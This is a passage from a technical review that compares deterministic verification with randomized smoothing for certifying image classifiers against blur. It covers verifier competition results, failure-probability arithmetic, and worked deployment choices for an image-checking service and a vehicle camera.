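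The detector has only 92,481 weights, and the network that imitates the blur has another 18,521, so size alone doesn't explain the timeouts. A second test on the same detector and backgrounds supports this. The researchers tested whether the score could fall when a fire becomes up to twice as bright. Brightness is a single number, and the picture changes linearly with it, so they could encode it as a layer, as Brückner and Lomuscio do for blur. The verifier resolved all 2,011 cases on an ordinary processor, taking 226 seconds on average. It proved the property for 56% and found counterexamples for 44%. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters and the form of the property strongly influence the difficulty. Their test changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

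The 548 proofs also have a gap, because they apply to the patches that the small network produces and not to those of the manufacturer's simulation. On examples not used in training, the two differed by less than the sensor's own noise, and Refaeli and colleagues regard this difference as negligible. But as with the surrogate network of Hao and colleagues, such tests can't rule out a larger error at an untested setting. Even an error below the noise could matter if the score clears the threshold by very little. The proofs also don't account for the noise itself.

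The network that imitates the sensor's blur has only four inputs and 25 outputs, so proving a limit on its error should be easier than for a surrogate that produces whole images. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify this network next. They could then widen each pixel's interval by the proven error, although the wider intervals would probably cause still more timeouts.

The same approach extends to changes that nobody can write down as a formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses image-generating networks to model these changes, such as snow, for a verifier. The proof then covers everything the generator can produce within set limits, so its practical value depends on how well the generator represents real snow.

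### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare verifiers each year in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on standard hardware. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

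The largest network was VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems, some of which allow one pixel to change and some all 150,528 pixel values. So a verifier can handle a network of that size, at least when the permitted changes suit it. Other results show how much depends on the type of network:

- On two small vision transformers, a newer design with many more kinds of non-linear step, α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the problems, although each network has fewer than 80,000 weights and each pixel could change by only one grey level. Another tool claimed to prove them all, but this set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so it can't reliably expose false proofs.
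- On networks for recognising traffic signs that restrict most weights to +1 or −1, the best tool found 36 counterexamples among 45 problems. No tool proved a single one robust.
- On 60 problems from networks trained to be easy to certify, the best tool solved 63%. An earlier run of α,β-CROWN had taken at least 100 seconds or timed out on 36 of them.

These percentages don't estimate how many ordinary pictures a verifier could certify, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones, and a counterexample counts as a solution just as a proof does. None of the problem sets the report describes concerns blur.

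| Disturbance | Work | Largest network | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, with sampling | Li and colleagues | ResNet-50, about 26 million weights | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
| Camera shake, box blur, sharpening | Brückner and Lomuscio | ResNet-18, 11.7 million weights | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 |
| Optical blur of a distant fire | Refaeli and colleagues | 92,481 weights, plus 18,521 for the blur | Infrared, 25 × 25 |
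| Changes to pixel values | Ladner and colleagues | VGG-16, 138 million weights | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |

Sampling can currently certify robustness to blur on much larger pictures than deterministic methods have handled. Li and colleagues used it to certify about half of their ImageNet test pictures against Gaussian blur up to s = 36. The VGG-16 proofs suggest that this gap may exist partly because researchers haven't tried deterministic methods on larger pictures. A one-parameter camera shake adds only one input, however large the picture is, so an ImageNet test would be a natural next step.

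The methods can't be ranked by their certified accuracies, because a nine-pixel streak is a different disturbance from a Gaussian blur of strength 36, the pictures differ in size, and Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on blurred pictures. A fair comparison would use the same blur, the same pictures and two copies of the same trained network, with smoothing applied to only one.

Such a comparison would also have to include the computation needed for each prediction, because a smoothed classifier runs the base classifier many times to label a picture, while a verified ordinary network runs only once.

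A proof without sampling still depends on correct software. The competition penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which received one penalty. Most of the last-placed tool's 955 penalties probably came from a bug that damaged its counterexamples. The second-placed tool had no penalties, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output their proofs so that a separate program can check each step.

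Two of the tools, NNV and its successor n2v, also include a sampling-based method that scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Smoothing without randomness

Smoothing scales well because it treats the network as a black box, and it doesn't always require sampling. Levine and Feizi (2021) showed this in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* for disturbances measured by their ℓ1 size, which is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. For example, changes of +0.03, −0.04 and +0.12 have an ℓ1 size of 0.19.

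A simple version of the method cuts each pixel's brightness range, from 0 to 1, at one point and replaces the pixel's value with the middle of the part it falls in. If an attacker changes a pixel by 0.02, only 2% of the possible cuts fall between the old and new values. For all other cuts, the base classifier receives the same value as before. Adding up these shares over all pixels shows that an attack of ℓ1 size 0.4 can change at most 40% of the votes, so a class with more than 90% of the votes keeps its majority.

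This sum is valid even if the cuts in different pixels depend on each other, so one number can set all the cuts, with a fixed offset for each pixel. Stored pictures have only 256 grey levels, so only 255 cuts matter. The program runs the base classifier once for each of them and counts the votes exactly. The resulting certificate has no failure probability α and still applies to any base classifier.

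Blur also depends on a single number, so it seems possible to count the vote exactly. Suppose a smoothed classifier always votes on 101 copies of a picture, blurred at strengths 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. If an attacker first blurs the picture by a whole number k, the new copies have strengths from k to 100 + k. All but k of them were in the original vote. A class that had 100 of the 101 votes therefore keeps at least 100 − k, which is a majority for every k up to 49.

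But an attacker can also choose a strength of 3.5. The copies then have strengths 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and so on, none of which were in the original vote. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem because pixel values come in fixed steps, but blur strengths don't. The classifier can't round the attacker's strength to a whole number because it sees only the blurred picture, not the strength of the blur.

The smoothing methods for blur by Li and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues both rely on sampling. Removing the sampling would require proving what the base classifier does between the whole-number blur strengths. A deterministic verifier could do this for a small network, but the method would then no longer treat the network as a black box.

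## Why are probabilistic guarantees judged less desirable in security-critical use?

The four published objections to probabilistic certificates are that sampling can produce a false certificate, that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, that sampling takes too long, and that real attackers don't keep to the certified disturbances. The last objection applies equally to deterministic certificates.

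### Who makes this judgement

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) accept that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but still call these methods "unsuitable for security-critical applications where certification guarantees must be absolute". The 2023 workshop abstract *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* describes probabilistic guarantees as "not enough for safety-critical scenarios due to false positive certificates". *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* states that regulated industries need formal guarantees before they can adopt neural networks for vision, and contrasts these guarantees with statistical verification. However, "formal" doesn't always exclude probabilistic guarantees, since Voráček counts randomized smoothing among the methods with formal guarantees.

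All three works introduce deterministic methods, so their authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of probabilistic ones. Brückner and Lomuscio, whose deterministic verifier proved robustness to camera shake, don't make the same argument. They divide verification methods by whether they always reach an answer given enough time, and they don't discuss sampling.

Other researchers stress that sampling scales to large datasets and networks. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a survey for the claim that only probabilistic methods do. This is no longer true for pixel changes, because verifiers have handled a network with 138 million weights and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson certify networks with over a billion. For blur, sampling still handles clearly larger pictures than other methods.

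The US standards institute NIST takes no position on how much risk is acceptable because this depends too much on the application, according to its catalogue of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

### A small chance of error

Any physical part can fail, so engineers normally set a limit on how often safety-critical equipment may fail dangerously, rather than demand an absolute guarantee. Designers of large airliners, for example, conventionally aim for each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours.

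Smoothing can reach similarly small failure probabilities. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is 3.53σ at α = 10⁻⁹, compared with 3.81σ at α = 0.001. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson object that more confidence requires significantly more noisy copies, but three times as many would restore the radius to 3.81σ if the votes were still unanimous.

But α = 10⁻⁹ doesn't mean one failure per billion hours, for three reasons:

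- α applies to each picture, not to each hour. For a camera that certifies 108,000 frames an hour, an hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ requires an α of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per frame, which lowers the largest radius to 3.41σ.
- An unjustified certificate isn't an accident. It does harm only if an attack exploits it and the vehicle then acts on the wrong answer.
- α leaves out most of the ways in which a classifier can fail. In the blur experiment of Li and colleagues, 48.4% of the ImageNet test pictures had no certificate for the correct label. That share is almost 500 times their α of 0.001.

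To estimate accidents per hour, an engineer needs to know how often the camera meets a harmful disturbance, how often the classifier then gives a wrong answer, and how often the rest of the vehicle fails to correct it. α limits only one small contribution to the classifier's error rate under disturbance, and a deterministic certificate removes only that contribution.

Sampling errors are also easier to contain than many other faults. If the procedure draws fresh noise for each frame, its errors in different frames are independent, so a vehicle that requires the same answer from several frames is very unlikely to accept a wrong one because of sampling alone. But a smeared lens affects every frame, and a weakness in the network can produce the same mistake each time.

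Nor does removing the sampling make a guarantee absolute, because a verifier's own software can contain errors.

The objection is stronger when an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, but a smaller α helps here too. At α = 10⁻⁹, a million attempts have at most a 0.1% chance of producing an unjustified certificate. An inspector can also run the certification twice, independently. If a claim about a fixed radius is false, both runs will certify it with probability at most α², or one in a million for α = 0.001.

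### A certificate for a different classifier

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out a different problem with smoothing certificates. Besides being probabilistic, they apply to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network. The paper compares smoothing with its own deterministic method, which certifies classifiers of text and other sequences against inserted, deleted or replaced symbols.

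The certificate applies to the classifier that votes over randomly disturbed copies of an image, not to the base classifier the operator already uses. An operator who computes certificates by voting but then runs the base classifier alone to save time has no guarantee. The base classifier's answer on the undisturbed image doesn't affect the certificate, because the random noise or blur strength has a continuous distribution and the probability of drawing exactly zero disturbance is zero. The base classifier could therefore mislabel the original image and still return the right class on practically every disturbed copy.

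The operator therefore has to install the voting procedure and retest the whole system. Compared with the original network, the smoothed classifier makes different mistakes on ordinary pictures, and usually more of them. It also sometimes abstains, which the original network never did, so any equipment that uses its answers needs a rule for handling abstentions.

But many deterministic methods also require a new network. The method in *LipNeXt* limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function is K-Lipschitz if a change of ℓ2 size δ in the input never changes the output by more than Kδ. If the sign of a single score decides between two classes, a score of 0.6 can't change sign until the input has changed by at least 0.6/K, so 0.6/K is a certified radius.

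A small K is hard to find. The simplest valid K for a network is the product of its layers' K values. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, K is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the radius is only 0.0006. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson keep K at 1 by building the network from operations that never increase distances. Most of its weights form orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it.

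This rules out ordinary convolutional layers. The researchers prove that, on a single channel with borders that wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to +1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its internal values by one position in each direction and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. An operator can't obtain this certificate for an existing ResNet and would have to train a new network of this type.

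The special design also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network of this design labels 85.0% of undisturbed pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 43.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42. A smoothed classifier that Voráček and Hein tested with their corrected sampling procedure reached a certified accuracy of 60.0% at the larger radius of 0.5. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differ, but it suggests that an operator who insists on deterministic certificates may get fewer of them.

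Verifiers such as the one Brückner and Lomuscio used can certify an ordinary network as it is, but they need its weights and structure. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), they also work efficiently on only a limited class of models, while smoothing needs only the network's outputs. The need for a replacement is therefore a strong objection when an approved network is already in service and small enough to verify. It matters little if the operator is choosing a new system or if a supplier won't disclose the weights.

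### Thousands of runs per picture

Voráček calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson add that this computing time has kept most experiments to 1,000 images or fewer, which limits what they can show about everyday performance.

The measured times don't favour deterministic methods in every respect:

| Method | Network and pictures | Time to certify one picture | Network runs per answer in use |
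|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with pixel noise, Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 110 seconds | Many |
| Smoothing with Gaussian blur, Li and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 45.7 seconds | Many |
| Verifier for camera shake, Brückner and Lomuscio | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About 75 to 300 seconds | One |
| Verifier for sensor blur, Refaeli and colleagues | Small wildfire detector | About three hours, including timeouts | One |
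| Lipschitz network, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson | Up to 2 billion weights, ImageNet | One run of the network | One |

Certifying blur with a verifier is clearly no faster than with smoothing, although the hardware differs. The verifier saves time only after certification, when the network is in use. Only the Lipschitz network provides both the answer and the certificate in a single run, but its certificate covers ℓ2 changes, which describe blur poorly.

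A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. At the speed of Li and colleagues, one blurred copy takes about 0.46 milliseconds, so a single processor has time for about 73 copies. Suppose that it uses 10 of them to pick the leading class and 63 to estimate that class's share. The table gives the largest blur it can then certify, with a mean strength of m = 10, if all 63 votes agree:

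| Permitted chance of an unjustified certificate | Largest certified blur strength s |
|---|---|
| 0.001 per frame | 15.7 |
| 0.001 per hour | 6.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 2.2 |

With 100,000 copies, the limit would be 89 at 0.001 per frame and still 79 at 0.001 per hour. The objection about residual error is therefore much stronger for a real-time system than for one that can run more slowly.

More hardware would help because the copies don't depend on each other, a point *Position* makes in favour of smoothing. But running all 100,000 blurred copies within one frame would take about 1,400 processors like the one in the experiment. Even a tenfold speedup, slightly more than the Laplace-bridged method achieved for pixel noise, would only cut Cohen and colleagues' 110 seconds to 11, and the camera records 330 frames in that time.

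Early stopping can save far more copies on easy pictures, but a real-time system must also meet its deadline on difficult ones. An attacker could supply pictures whose vote share lies close to the required level, so that the procedure needs as many copies as it is allowed. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on energy use and response time among the threats to a system's availability. A fixed limit on the number of copies solves the timing problem, but the system will then refuse to certify some pictures it could have certified with more time.

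The quick test by Zargarbashi and colleagues needs far fewer runs, but its guarantee holds only on average. It is therefore better suited to a service where the overall error rate is what matters than to one that faces attackers.

An operator can also certify test pictures in advance and use the vehicle's processor only for predictions. At Li and colleagues' speed, a vote over 100 copies takes about 46 milliseconds, so two processors could keep up with the camera. The certificates then apply only to the test pictures, and predictions for new frames have no certificates.

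### Attacks outside the certified set

Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, a classifier misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and high-security systems misidentify people wearing glasses. The attackers didn't use blur, so even a perfect certificate against Gaussian blur would not have prevented any of these failures.

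Even if an attacker uses blur, it needn't be the Gaussian blur that the certificate covers. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) designed the first attack that adjusts the motion blur in a picture until the network fails. They report high success rates with blur that still looks natural, so a person examining the picture would probably blame the camera.

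The same objection applies to deterministic certificates. Like smoothing, a deterministic verifier proves a statement about a specified set of images, and an attacker can use an image outside that set. Removing the failure probability α does not enlarge the set. Brückner and Lomuscio's camera-shake proofs cover a few streak directions, and the proofs by Refaeli and colleagues apply to the output of a network that imitates the sensor's blur.

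A certificate that covers more kinds of disturbance gives more protection but is much harder to obtain. Brückner and Lomuscio report that the method of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which covers every averaging kernel of a given size, could certify at most 30% of images with kernels three pixels wide, and in the worst case none, even on small networks.

One practical advantage of deterministic verifiers is that engineers can examine the counterexamples these tools find, decide whether a real camera could produce them, and retrain the network if so. A smoothing procedure that abstains or returns a small radius provides no such examples.

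*Position* criticises both kinds of certificate. It warns that they may amount to "security theater", because an operator who believes a classifier is provably safe might leave out other protection. It also points to threats that no certificate of this sort addresses, such as hidden behaviour planted during training and theft of the model. These are good reasons to keep other defences, but not to prefer one kind of certificate over the other.

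### Choosing for an overnight image check

Suppose a company receives 2,000 photographs a day from sellers and checks them overnight for prohibited goods. A supplier provides the classifier as a program that the company can run but not inspect. A dishonest seller may change pixel values slightly to get a prohibited item past the check.

A probabilistic certificate suits this task. The company can't use a verifier because it doesn't have the program's weights, but it can still smooth the program, adding a denoiser in front if the program performs badly on noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds per picture. At that rate, the batch takes 61 processor-hours, or one night on seven processors, plus the time for any denoiser.

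With α = 10⁻⁹, the chance of even one unjustified certificate in ten years, or 7.3 million pictures, is below 1%. A certificate for pixel noise also protects against changes made before the photograph arrived. If the company certifies a photograph as harmless within a radius R, and the seller had changed it by less than R, the certificate also covers the original, so the seller can't have disguised a prohibited item that the smoothed classifier would have recognised.

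Photographs without a certificate go to a human reviewer. The reviewer could receive about half the batch if certification succeeds as often as it did for Cohen and colleagues at radius 0.5, and fewer with newer methods. An attacker gains nothing by forcing the classifier to abstain, because the photograph then gets closer attention.

A blur certificate for the received photograph guarantees little about a sharper original, so the company would do better to reject visibly blurred photographs and ask for new ones.

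### Choosing for a vehicle camera

Suppose a vehicle uses a network about the size of ResNet-18 to recognise road signs in 32 × 32 pixel image crops. Vibration causes motion blur, and the system has 33 milliseconds to respond. The manufacturer has access to the network's weights and can choose which network to use.

A deterministic proof before the vehicle goes on the road is the better choice here. At 75 to 300 seconds per proof, checking 1,000 cut-outs for four directions of shake would take 3.5 to 14 days on one server. The manufacturer can add any counterexamples to the training data and repeat the check. Once in use, the network needs only one run per cut-out and never abstains because of a close vote, so an attacker can't exploit abstention to make the vehicle brake.

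The manufacturer still can't claim absolute certainty about the road. The individual proofs involve no sampling, but they cover only 1,000 test cut-outs, and the vehicle will see millions of new ones. Any conclusion about those new cut-outs depends on sampling. If the test cut-outs are a random sample of road conditions and the verifier proves all of them robust, the manufacturer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.3% of similar cut-outs are robust too. This is the same Clopper–Pearson calculation that smoothing uses for a unanimous vote.

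The choice would change if the vehicle needed a network too large to verify, or if the main danger were Gaussian blur over a wide range of strengths. The manufacturer could then certify test pictures by smoothing, with 100,000 copies of each and a very small α. The vehicle would have to run the smoothed classifier too, which requires enough processing power for a vote on every frame. It would also need a safe response when the vote is too close to call, such as slowing gently while the camera captures another image.
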